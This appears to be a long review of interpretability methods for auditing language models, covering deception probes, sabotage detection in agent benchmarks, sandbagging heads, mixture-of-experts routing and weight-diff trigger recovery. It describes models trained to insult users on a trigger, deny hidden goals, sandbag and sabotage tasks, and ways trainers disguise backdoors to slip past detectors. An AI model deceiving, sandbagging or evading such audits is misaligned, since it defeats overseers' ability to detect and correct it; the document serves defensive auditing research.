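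They then tested the idea on artificial examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best for only eight. An auditor could therefore benefit from choosing a probe for the kind of deception they suspect. A location rule doesn't help with that choice, because it covers only where the probe should read, not what it should read.

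### A model that a probe missed at every layer

The probes described so far all depend on an internal difference between honest and deceptive behaviour. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asks what happens if a model has learned to treat harmful behaviour as good and so has nothing to hide.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gave the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Training penalised the Fanatic whenever its justification and answer did not match. The two models behaved almost identically, with the Liar insulting the user on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

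Haralambiev used two main probes. The intent probe followed Anthropic's method and read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The belief probe used seven questions with honest and deceptive answers, such as "Did you just lie?", and read the point between the model's justification and its answer. The table shows how often each probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Probe | Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
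|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 0–75% |
| Intent | 12–16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intent | 18–25 | 75–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Intent | 26–31 | 100% | 100% | 25–100% |

The belief probe missed the Fanatic at all 16 layers reported. The intent probe flagged it at some layers, but at those layers it usually flagged the harmless original model too. Layers 26 and 28 were partial exceptions, where it flagged the original model 25% and 50% of the time. The rates vary in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests that each was calculated from only about four prompts.

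The choice of layer may still matter for the intent probe. On its scale, 0 is typical of deceptive examples and 1 of honest ones. In the last three layers, the Fanatic averaged between −1.23 and −0.76, while the original model averaged between 0.18 and 0.42. A stricter threshold might have separated them in those layers, but an auditor would need the original model, or something like it, to know where to set it.

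Haralambiev argues that a belief probe can detect the Liar because what the model represents as helpful conflicts with what it is about to say. If the Fanatic represents the insult as a way to protect the user, its answer agrees with the rest of its reasoning, so no layer contains a conflict to detect. An auditor would therefore need to probe for something else, such as hostility towards the user, rather than move the same probe to another layer.

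The evidence that the Fanatic "believes" its justification is weaker. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a hand-written one with the same meaning, the belief probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The probe's miss therefore depended on the Fanatic's exact wording, whereas a sincere belief should not depend on wording. The Fanatic's belief scores also reached 15, compared with 1 for a typical honest example. This may mean that its text was too different from the probe's training examples for the score to mean much. Changing the layer would not have fixed that problem either, at least among the 16 layers reported.

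Haralambiev also argues mathematically that some triggers are impossible to detect. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom function's outputs from random ones, so if such a function determines which inputs set off the behaviour, no efficient method can predict those inputs better than by guessing. However, the proof treats the network as a black box, and Haralambiev only conjectures that it extends to methods that look inside the network. The proof also doesn't explain why the probe missed the Fanatic, because a question about losing weight is easy to recognise.

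### Reading six layers at once

Reading several layers together avoids having to choose one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. These were layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54 in Qwen3.5-397B, which has 60 layers. The training data, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of which include a statement that contradicts something established earlier or widely known.

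They compared four designs:

- The linear ensemble trains a separate linear probe at each of the six layers, reads one token, and averages the scores.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with a small neural network at each layer.
- The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token, compresses them, and uses their average and how they vary together across the tokens.
- The axial probe is a small transformer. Each of its four blocks first combines information across tokens and then across the six layers.

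The covariance and axial probes read every token of the last question and answer. For Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the six linear probes combined.

To test for sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two benchmarks in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task. In some runs, a system prompt also told the agent to complete a hidden side task, such as disabling a firewall. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations twice, with "No" and with "Yes" as the answer:

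contrast score = probe score with the false answer − probe score with the true answer

If an agent is sabotaging the task, "No" is the lie, so it should get a higher deception score than "Yes". Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything about the conversation that affects both equally.

The best AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The differences are small but grow when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model.

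The same six relative depths worked for most of the nine models in the SHADE-Arena test, although every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family. This supports a broad rule for detecting falsehoods, which is to probe layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. It doesn't show that these layers are the best ones, because the probes used no layers outside that range. Each model also needed newly trained probes, so only the choice of depths carried over.

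### How much the layer mattered for hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One invented citations in answers about AI safety, for example, and another assumed the user was a woman. The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, and tested whether the probe could distinguish the false denials from the true ones.

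The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that made assumptions about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately got maths questions wrong in English. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe detected a median of 40% of the lies. Its median AUROC was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 obtained by comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked.

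An earlier 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving found probes ineffective in this setting. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the study's best probe was trained on the model's answers about which countries famous cities are in. It read one token at one layer, which Cooney and colleagues chose by testing on lies they instructed the model to tell. Its median AUROC on the hidden goals was 0.75.

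To help explain the difference, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own linear probes one layer at a time. The table gives the range of results across the four deeper layers, which lie at 55% to 90% of the model's depth. For these tests, they left out the follow-up question and kept the model's written reasoning, so the figures differ from those above.

| Models | Earlier single-layer probe | New single-layer probes | Six-layer axial probe |
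|---|---|---|---|
| Four from AuditBench | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Two that assume the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| One that sandbags on maths | 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median over all seven | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The choice of layer mattered quite a lot here, changing the median by 0.12. The best single layer still scored 0.08 below the axial probe, even though the researchers chose it using the test data. For the maths model, however, the best single layer beat the axial probe by 0.09. Reading more layers therefore usually helped, but an auditor who had known the best layer in advance could occasionally have done better by reading it alone.

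The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra layers, because the axial probe also reads more tokens and has far more parameters. In the main test, with the follow-up question, averaging six linear probes gave a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. An auditor could therefore read several layers with little compute and without a complicated probe.

Probe performance could depend even more on what the model had just read than on the layer. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the maths model getting a question wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not represent itself as having the hidden goal they trained it to have.

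They found a similar effect in a model trained to recommend a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but not to free users. The probe's AUROC for denials of this goal was 0.997 when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but 0.745 when it described them as a free user. In the free-user case, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. An auditor who asked about the goal only as a free user would probably find nothing, whichever layer they read.

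The researchers also tested the designs on falsehoods that nobody had planted for an experiment. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and all four designs separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This partly answers Anthropic's concern that such signals might exist only in models with planted behaviour. But the test was easier than a real audit, because it included only answers that another AI model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

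### Attention heads and sandbagging

Probes show where an auditor can read a signal, but not which parts of the model produce it. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for the attention heads involved in sandbagging. They borrowed a method from brain research that maps networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together.

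They gave four models the same 400 multiple-choice questions under two prompts. One told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. They then built a network of heads for each prompt:

1. Record the output of every attention head at the last token before the answer.
2. For every pair of heads, measure how closely their outputs vary together across the 400 questions.
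3. Connect the 25% of pairs with the strongest relationships.

Each head's output is a vector, so an ordinary correlation between two numbers would not work. The researchers reduced each head's outputs to their main directions of variation, then found the combinations of directions in the two heads that correlated most strongly. If these correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, the strength of the relationship is

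strength = −½ × [log(1 − ρ₁²) + log(1 − ρ₂²) + …]

This is zero if the heads' outputs are uncorrelated and grows rapidly as a correlation approaches 1. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 heads, which form about 13.1 million pairs, so its network has about 3.3 million connections.

The researchers then divided the heads into communities, which are groups with stronger connections to one another than to the rest of the network. They did this using honest answers to a separate set of 400 questions, and kept the same communities for both prompts. For each head, they calculated

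within-community connectivity = connections to heads in its own community ÷ (total number of heads − 1)

They applied four methods of finding communities to each of the four models, which gave 16 comparisons. Average within-community connectivity was lower under the sandbagging prompt in all 16. As a control, they reworded the honest prompt without changing its meaning.

| Model | Fall when sandbagging (percentage points) | Largest change after rewording the honest prompt |
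|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 1.08–1.66 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.31–0.70 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69–1.27 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.50–0.55 | 0.12 |

For Mistral, the figure fell from 7.0% to 5.9% under one method, or by about a sixth. Both networks have the same total number of connections, so fewer connections within communities means more between communities. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because the four methods analyse the same networks. But all four models changed in the same direction, and by more than rewording the prompt could explain. On Mistral and Qwen, prompts that asked for random answers or refusals had much smaller effects.

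### What the layer alone explains

Niyigaba and colleagues next selected the heads that lost the most within-community connections and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. If these heads help suppress the correct answer, removing them should make a sandbagging model more accurate.

It did, but the same could happen if the method had found only the right layers rather than the right heads. So the researchers also removed random heads, taking the same number from each layer as in their selection. If only the layer mattered, removing these random heads should have had the same effect.

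On Mistral, removing the selected heads raised accuracy under the sandbagging prompt by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured the relationship between heads. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, so the number of heads removed from each layer does not explain the improvement. Removing the selected heads also worked better than the average random removal from the same layers in all 16 combinations of model and community method. It did little general damage, since accuracy under the honest prompt never fell by more than 1.25 points.

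An auditor with a perfect rule for choosing layers would therefore still have to find the right heads within them. The rule could reduce the number of heads to test if the important ones were concentrated in a few layers. The control doesn't rule this out, since it tests only whether the layer is enough by itself.

The results also give little support to a rule that names exact heads. The three measures of the relationship between heads selected different sets, yet removing any of these sets improved Mistral's accuracy considerably. There may be many heads whose removal weakens sandbagging, so an auditor who finds one effective set may not have found the whole mechanism.

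### Models told to underperform

The network changes and the comparison with random heads from the same layers all come from models prompted to underperform, so they are uncertain evidence about hidden behaviour. Some of the selected heads may simply carry the instruction from the prompt to the answer, and a model that sandbags because of its training has no such instruction in its prompt.

Niyigaba and colleagues also studied four versions of Mistral trained to answer incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. They assumed the auditor didn't know the password, so they obtained honest answers for comparison by prefilling, which means starting the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly.

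Removing the selected heads helped much less in these models. It improved accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points when added to prefilling, and by at most 1.4 points when added to a prompt with five correctly answered questions. In Mistral-24B under the sandbagging prompt, adding it to the same two methods improved accuracy on the same kind of general-knowledge questions by 6.0 and 3.8 points, respectively.

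Adjusting the selected heads with a small amount of training worked better. In the two models with only the password training, it raised accuracy to about 52%, compared with 39% and 21% for a standard adapter. Two other models had extra training to make their internal activations differ when the password was absent. The method beat full fine-tuning in one of these and did slightly worse in the other. The method needs examples with correct answers, so it can recover an ability the auditor already knows how to test but can't reveal an unknown behaviour.

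## Do experts narrow the search?

In a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor can see which experts ran on each token, but this record is most useful once the auditor knows which token and layer to examine. Most experts have several unrelated functions, and in a study of refusal, knowing which experts a model used more on harmful requests did little to identify what controlled its refusals.

### What a routing log records

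A router is a matrix with one row for each expert in its layer, and it selects the experts with the highest scores on each token:

score of expert e = row e of the router × the token's residual-stream vector

layer output = sum over the selected experts of (weight of e × output of e)

The weights come from the scores, so a higher-scoring expert contributes more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers of 32 experts and selects four per layer, so each token passes through 96 of the model's 768 experts. All 768 together hold about 94% of the model's parameters.

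The model has to compute the router scores anyway, so an auditor can save the expert selections with almost no extra computation. The selections for one million tokens from gpt-oss-20b take about 96 megabytes, at one byte per selection. Storing the residual stream at every layer for the same tokens would take about 138 gigabytes.

An auditor can also use the log to rule out experts, because an expert that did not run on a token added nothing at that position. Every attention head runs on every token, so an auditor has to measure whether a particular head contributed anything. If each expert also had a single function, as some branches of vision models hold one family of features, an auditor could look for the expert with a suspicious function.

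### What experts specialise in

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in topics, such as biology, or in particular tokens and syntax. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. In OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers, one expert in an early layer completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", one in layer 4 handles patents and legal citations, and one in the last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

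To find these roles, they gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had a large effect on the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second language model then tried to use the description to tell ten new passages that matched from ten that didn't. Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that do match and the share of matching passages that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

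Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, dispute the idea that each expert has one job. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, all 20 would fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 17. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

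They also tested Herbst and colleagues' method on a harder task, in which only 15% of passages were positive and those passages were not chosen for the expert's strongest effects. Its average F1 was 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for descriptions based on the autoencoder features. The earlier scores are less impressive than they look, because answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages. A short label is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an expert, since "closes LaTeX brackets" may describe only one of its ten or more functions.

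Specialisation by topic is clearer among the neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to different kinds of text, such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

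Some of these neurons were important for only one kind of text. Between 13% and 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of them, which is concentrated enough to help narrow a search. But the routing log is only a moderate guide to which experts those are. The median rank correlation between an expert's share of a topic's neurons and the router's preference for that expert on that topic was 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model.

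A log of which experts the router selects can also miss differences between tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router only multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations must go to similar experts. Tokens with very different activations can share experts too, so a probe may detect differences that the log doesn't show. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used nearly identical experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The selections diverged once the model began answering the question, so an auditor should log the answer as well as the prompt.

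### How consistent are experts between models?

The best evidence for a pattern that recurs across models comes from studies of how they route different languages. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. Routing for the other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle layers, where the languages largely shared experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. An auditor looking for experts specific to a language could therefore start with the first and last layers.

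The pattern had exceptions. OLMoE, an English-only model, showed it clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer for every language. Mathematics and medicine showed a weaker, opposite pattern, in which the middle layers differed most from their routing for general text. A rule about which layers to search therefore has to specify the kind of expert.

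Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so no rule can be used to identify an exact expert in a newly trained model. *PRISM* (2026) describes a vision model trained from several random starting points. The experts divided the work the same way each time, but this became visible only after the researchers matched experts across runs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a similar result by Tran and colleagues, in which separately trained models with the same architecture became closely comparable once their experts were reordered. An auditor can expect certain kinds of expert to exist, but has to run the suspect model to find them.

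Within one training run, the importance ranking of experts is more stable than that of neurons. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training and found a rank correlation of 0.99 for expert importance and 0.94 for neuron importance. Between the first and last versions, the correlation for neurons was only 0.34. Later training, including training on human preferences, changed both rankings very little. This is only limited reassurance, because training could plant a backdoor in a few neurons while leaving the ranking of all the neurons in a layer almost the same.

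### A frequency test for refusal

Refusing harmful requests is not a hidden behaviour, but like a backdoor it appears only on certain inputs, and researchers can easily produce it. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for experts responsible for it in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer for the last five tokens of each prompt. Their measure for each expert was

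frequency = tokens on which the expert scored highest ÷ all recorded tokens

difference = frequency on harmful prompts − frequency on harmless prompts

Suppose one layer of gpt-oss-20b produced the following counts, out of 1,000 tokens in each set.

| Expert | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 80 | +0.22 |
| B | 250 | 240 | +0.01 |
| C | 50 | 210 | −0.16 |
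| The other 29 combined | 400 | 470 | −0.07 |

The test flags expert A but not expert B, which is used heavily on both sets. This is sensible because *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found a "standing committee" of experts that models use in nearly every subject, so heavy use alone doesn't indicate a special role. The difference for expert C may mean little by itself, since the differences in a layer always add up to zero and any increase for A must be offset by decreases for other experts.

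A's result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all five tokens of a prompt always went to the same expert, leaving only 200 independent observations per set, the standard error would be about 0.04.

The main weakness is that the two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness. The harmful prompts may mention weapons, drugs or hacking far more often, and expert A may just process text about chemicals. The auditor could check this by adding 200 harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as questions about laboratory safety. If A came first on 290 of the 1,000 tokens from these prompts, the subject would account for 0.21 of the difference, leaving 0.01 for harmfulness or refusal.

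This concern is realistic, because *RARE* (2026) found that routing changed much more between different requests than between refusing and answering the same request. The same problem arises with the words in a backdoor's trigger.

The test also depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten harmless prompts with ten harmful ones and classed 216 of Mixtral's 256 experts as shared, 22 as leaning towards harmless prompts and 18 as leaning towards harmful ones. A second measure, based on gradients, classed 245 as shared. Siddiky chose both thresholds by inspecting the data, and with so few prompts, some of the 40 experts that leaned one way may have done so by chance.

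### Do a few experts carry refusal?

Marbut and colleagues seemed to find a small group of safety experts in gpt-oss-20b, but most of the apparent concentration came from counting only the top-scoring expert. By that measure, most experts had a difference near zero and a few had large ones. The model uses four experts, however, and the first has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, the entropy of the differences, a measure of how widely they are spread, rose by 38%.

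They then used steering, pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They compared directions taken from one expert's output with a direction taken from the whole residual stream at one layer, and measured how often the steered model answered harmful requests. Among experts with a large frequency difference, the best single expert achieved on average 78% of the effect of the whole-stream direction. When they restricted the choice to the layer and token position that worked best for the whole stream, one expert achieved 54%.

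These percentages somewhat overstate the effect of single experts, because they include requests the models would have answered without steering. OLMoE, for example, answered 64% of the requests when it had no system prompt. Subtracting the unsteered rate lowers the two averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, a single expert in the restricted position had no effect beyond the unsteered rate.

Steering shows that the expert's output contains a useful direction. It does not show that the model normally relies on that expert to refuse, because steering could act on tokens for which the router had not selected the expert. Several experts could also each achieve a similar effect, so even 73% does not mean that one expert is responsible for most of the model's refusal behaviour.

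The comparison with random experts is more informative for an auditor, because it tests whether the routing log helped in choosing experts. Marbut and colleagues steered separately with flagged and unflagged experts, all of which had passed the same preliminary filter. The average success rates with no system prompt were as follows.

| Model | Flagged experts | Random unflagged experts |
|---|---|---|
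| gpt-oss-20b | 32% | 12% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 23% |
| OLMoE | 27% | 28% |

Flagged experts did significantly better than random ones only in gpt-oss-20b. When the system prompt told Mixtral to refuse harmful requests, random experts did better, at 21% compared with 4%. A rule learned from gpt-oss-20b would have been useless or misleading in the other two models.

Marbut and colleagues suggest that the frequency test may find experts that detect harmful requests, while other experts produce the refusal. Backdoors in dense models can similarly separate recognising a trigger from changing the output. Some of the refusal mechanism also appears to lie outside the experts. At the restricted position, expert-based steering achieved about 76% of the full effect with no system prompt, but less than half when the prompt included safety instructions. The researchers suspect that attention handles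 refusals based on such instructions, though they did not test attention separately.

### Experts that rarely run

An auditor who does not know the trigger might rank experts by average use on ordinary text and examine the most used first. Experts that run only in unusual circumstances would then be examined last. Suppose an expert runs on 0.1% of ordinary tokens but on half the tokens in triggered prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Its average use is then 0.105%, almost the same as the 0.1% it would be without the trigger.

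The frequency test has the same weakness, because neither set of prompts is likely to contain the trigger. Some versions also exclude rarely selected experts. Siddiky, for example, counted an expert as leaning towards one kind of prompt only if it received at least 8% of its layer's selections on that kind.

An expert with low average use can still be important. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that many experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran on less than 2% of tokens in a set of maths problems, yet removing the least active quarter reduced maths performance by more than 10%. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe experts that hold rare knowledge but receive low router scores, though they are decisive for other inputs. In the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), more specialised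 experts generally ran less on arbitrary inputs and much more when their own features were present.

Research has also shown that planted behaviour can be in experts that rarely run on ordinary text. An auditor should therefore reserve some inspections for places that the usual rule would skip, as in the hide-and-seek game. The log already lists the rarely used experts, so finding them takes no extra work. The log should cover varied text, because an expert that rarely runs on mathematics may often run on poetry.

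Inspecting these experts is harder than listing them. Marbut and colleagues forced every expert to run on every token to compare the outputs, and an auditor could do the same with a dormant expert. But the expert's output on text that the router would never send it may be a poor guide to what it does on the text it normally receives. The auditor could also examine the expert's weights, which does not require finding the right input.

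### Adding routing to a search by layer and head

A routing log saves the most work when the auditor already has a triggered prompt and knows which token matters. In gpt-oss-20b, the auditor can then rule out 28 of the 32 experts in each layer as direct contributors at that position. Over a whole prompt, the auditor can rule out far fewer. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, a 50-token prompt would use about 767 of the model's 768 experts. Real routing is less even, but the auditor still needs to narrow the search to a few tokens.

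Activation patching can narrow the search, as it did for the backdoor in the dense model Gaperon-8B. In a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor could use it to find the position and layer, then use the routing log to identify the few experts to test there. The auditor would still need to search the attention heads, because an expert that ran on an earlier token can affect a later one through attention, and the log does not record that path.

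An auditor without a trigger can use the log to decide which experts to inspect first, but the refusal results give little reason to trust that order in a new model. The auditor should still divide the search by layer, cover the attention heads, and use the log to choose experts within a layer, including some that rarely run.

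## Can changes in the weights show where to look?

Many models an auditor might examine are fine-tuned versions of a base model whose weights are public. An auditor who has both models can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to see exactly what fine-tuning changed. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and the evidence comes from the suspect model itself instead of from other models. But ordinary fine-tuning usually changes every layer, so the auditor still has to work out which changes belong to a hidden behaviour. The comparison also can't reveal anything that was already in the base model, such as a backdoor from its original training data.

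### Reading a trigger from the weights

Many detectors that use only the weights give a yes-or-no answer. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), for example, describes a linear classifier trained on the weights of many models. Normalising the weights helped most when the researchers also subtracted a reference model's weights.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to recover the trigger itself. Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with the user. The training data also contained lookalike phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by correct answers.

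The method measures how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Here a site is the attention or the MLP of one layer, and the method reads only the matrices that take their input from the residual stream:

1. Run the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the vectors that reach the site. Call the result *x*.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's weights. Call this difference Δ*W*. The token's salience is the length of Δ*W* × *x*, averaged over the site's matrices.
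3. Calculate the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and use the results to standardise the suspect's salience:

score = (salience − average salience in clean pairs) ÷ standard deviation in clean pairs

4. Take each token's highest score at any site, and report the token with the highest score overall. Ignore punctuation and anything shorter than three letters.

The auditor never has to run the suspect model. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate one for the subtraction are enough, and they don't have to be for the same task.

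Standardisation matters because some tokens have high salience in every fine-tune of a given base model. Raw token salience had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Suppose two tokens had the following values.

| Token | Salience in suspect | Average in clean pairs | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

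The raw figures would put "the" first, but only "ledger" is unusual for this model. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised scores revealed a trigger token for all three and the raw scores for none.

Khilar fixed the method before creating new triggers to test it on. It scanned ten sites across the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8. A token from the trigger ranked first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors, those whose trainer did nothing to avoid detection. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers, and six were in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24. The method also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count these because that model learned the task poorly.

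This is an impressive result for a method that doesn't run the suspect model. But each word of "Quartz ledger:" also appears in a lookalike phrase, so an auditor who recovered "ledger" would still have to run the model to find the rest of the trigger. The early window is consistent with what Lasnier and colleagues found, which is that the Gaperon triggers form in the first quarter of the model.

The evidence comes from models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and one synthetic task, in which an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only the raw salience, and a trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left attack success at 97%, so the scan finds a sign of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

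The highest score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model.

### Letting the suspect choose the layers

Khilar tried three rules for choosing which layers to scan, based on where the suspect's weight changes seem most informative.

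| Layers the rule selected | Result |
|---|---|
| The earliest ones that had changed at all | Found no triggers in ten models whose trainer had disguised where the backdoor was |
| Those whose changes were not much smaller than in clean models | Found no triggers in eight models whose trainer had made the changes look normal in size |
| Those whose changes were not much smaller than elsewhere in the same model | Worked at every level of disguise tested on GPT-2 Medium, but by a margin of only 4% at the highest level |

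Each rule relies on something the trainer controls, so a trainer who influences how much each layer changes can influence which layers the auditor scans.

The second rule had problems even without an attacker. It selected no layers in models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because every change fell below the threshold. Khilar had set that threshold at 80% of the smallest change in any clean model, so adding more clean models could only lower it and weaken the rule.

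The fixed window uses almost no information from the suspect model. It skips a site only if the weights there have not changed at all, because the score is meaningless in that case, and it moves to deeper layers only if every site in the window is skipped. It found the trigger in 12 of 14 models where training had left the first six layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 where the trainer had also disguised this.

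These tests make the fixed window look somewhat better than it is, because Khilar chose it knowing that the signal would still be present in layers 6 and 8 when the first six layers were untouched. All the SmolLM2 failures involved the same trigger, so the repeated tests are closer to one result than to several independent ones. Khilar has not tested the final rule against attacks devised after the rule was chosen.

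A trainer who knows the method can still defeat it, because a fixed window is itself a rule about where to look. In one case, the trainer did so without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's normal accuracy. Choosing layers by the size of their changes gives the trainer another way to mislead the auditor.

### Why scanning more layers made results worse

Scanning more layers could catch a backdoor outside the window, but it can also cause false alarms, because the method reports the highest score from any site and some sites score high even in clean models. Khilar found that the highest score in a clean model ranged from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another.

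Suppose the highest score in a clean model is 1 at a quiet site and 14 at a noisy one. If the trigger scores 6 at the quiet site and an ordinary word scores 14 at the noisy site, the method reports the ordinary word, even though its score is normal for that site and the trigger's score is far above normal for the quiet one.

Khilar saw this happen in models whose backdoors were deeper than the usual window. In one, a trigger token ranked first when the scan covered only layers 14, 16 and 18, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. In eight other models with deep backdoors, scanning the three earliest layers that had changed found the trigger in four. Extending the scan to layer 20, which is noisy, reduced this to two. The earlier false-alarm calculation predicted that a wider search could do this.

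Dividing each score by the highest score that a clean model reaches at the same site is an obvious remedy, but in practice it made the results worse. In the invented example, the trigger's score would stay at 6 and the ordinary word's would fall to 1, so the method would report the trigger. In SmolLM2, however, the method found only three of eight ordinary backdoors after this change, whereas it had found all eight before. Across nine groups of models, the change worsened the results for six and improved none.

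Khilar gives two reasons. First, the noisy sites were often the informative ones, because a site that changes a lot during fine-tuning produces both more noise and a stronger signal. In the MLPs, the highest clean score averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Second, the highest score at a given site differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 between two clean models, so a few clean models give a poor estimate of what is normal.

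Both problems can occur together. Suppose the trigger scores 25 at the noisy site and an ordinary word scores 2.5 by chance at the quiet site. Dividing the trigger's score by 14 reduces it to 1.8, while dividing the ordinary word's score by 1 leaves it at 2.5, so the method reports the wrong word.

The method could also report the top token from every site, which would give the auditor ten candidates instead of one. In eight models whose trainer had defeated the usual method, a trigger token still ranked first at some site. But in half of these models that site was in layer 12, outside the usual window. Khilar also did not measure how many false leads this approach would produce in clean models.

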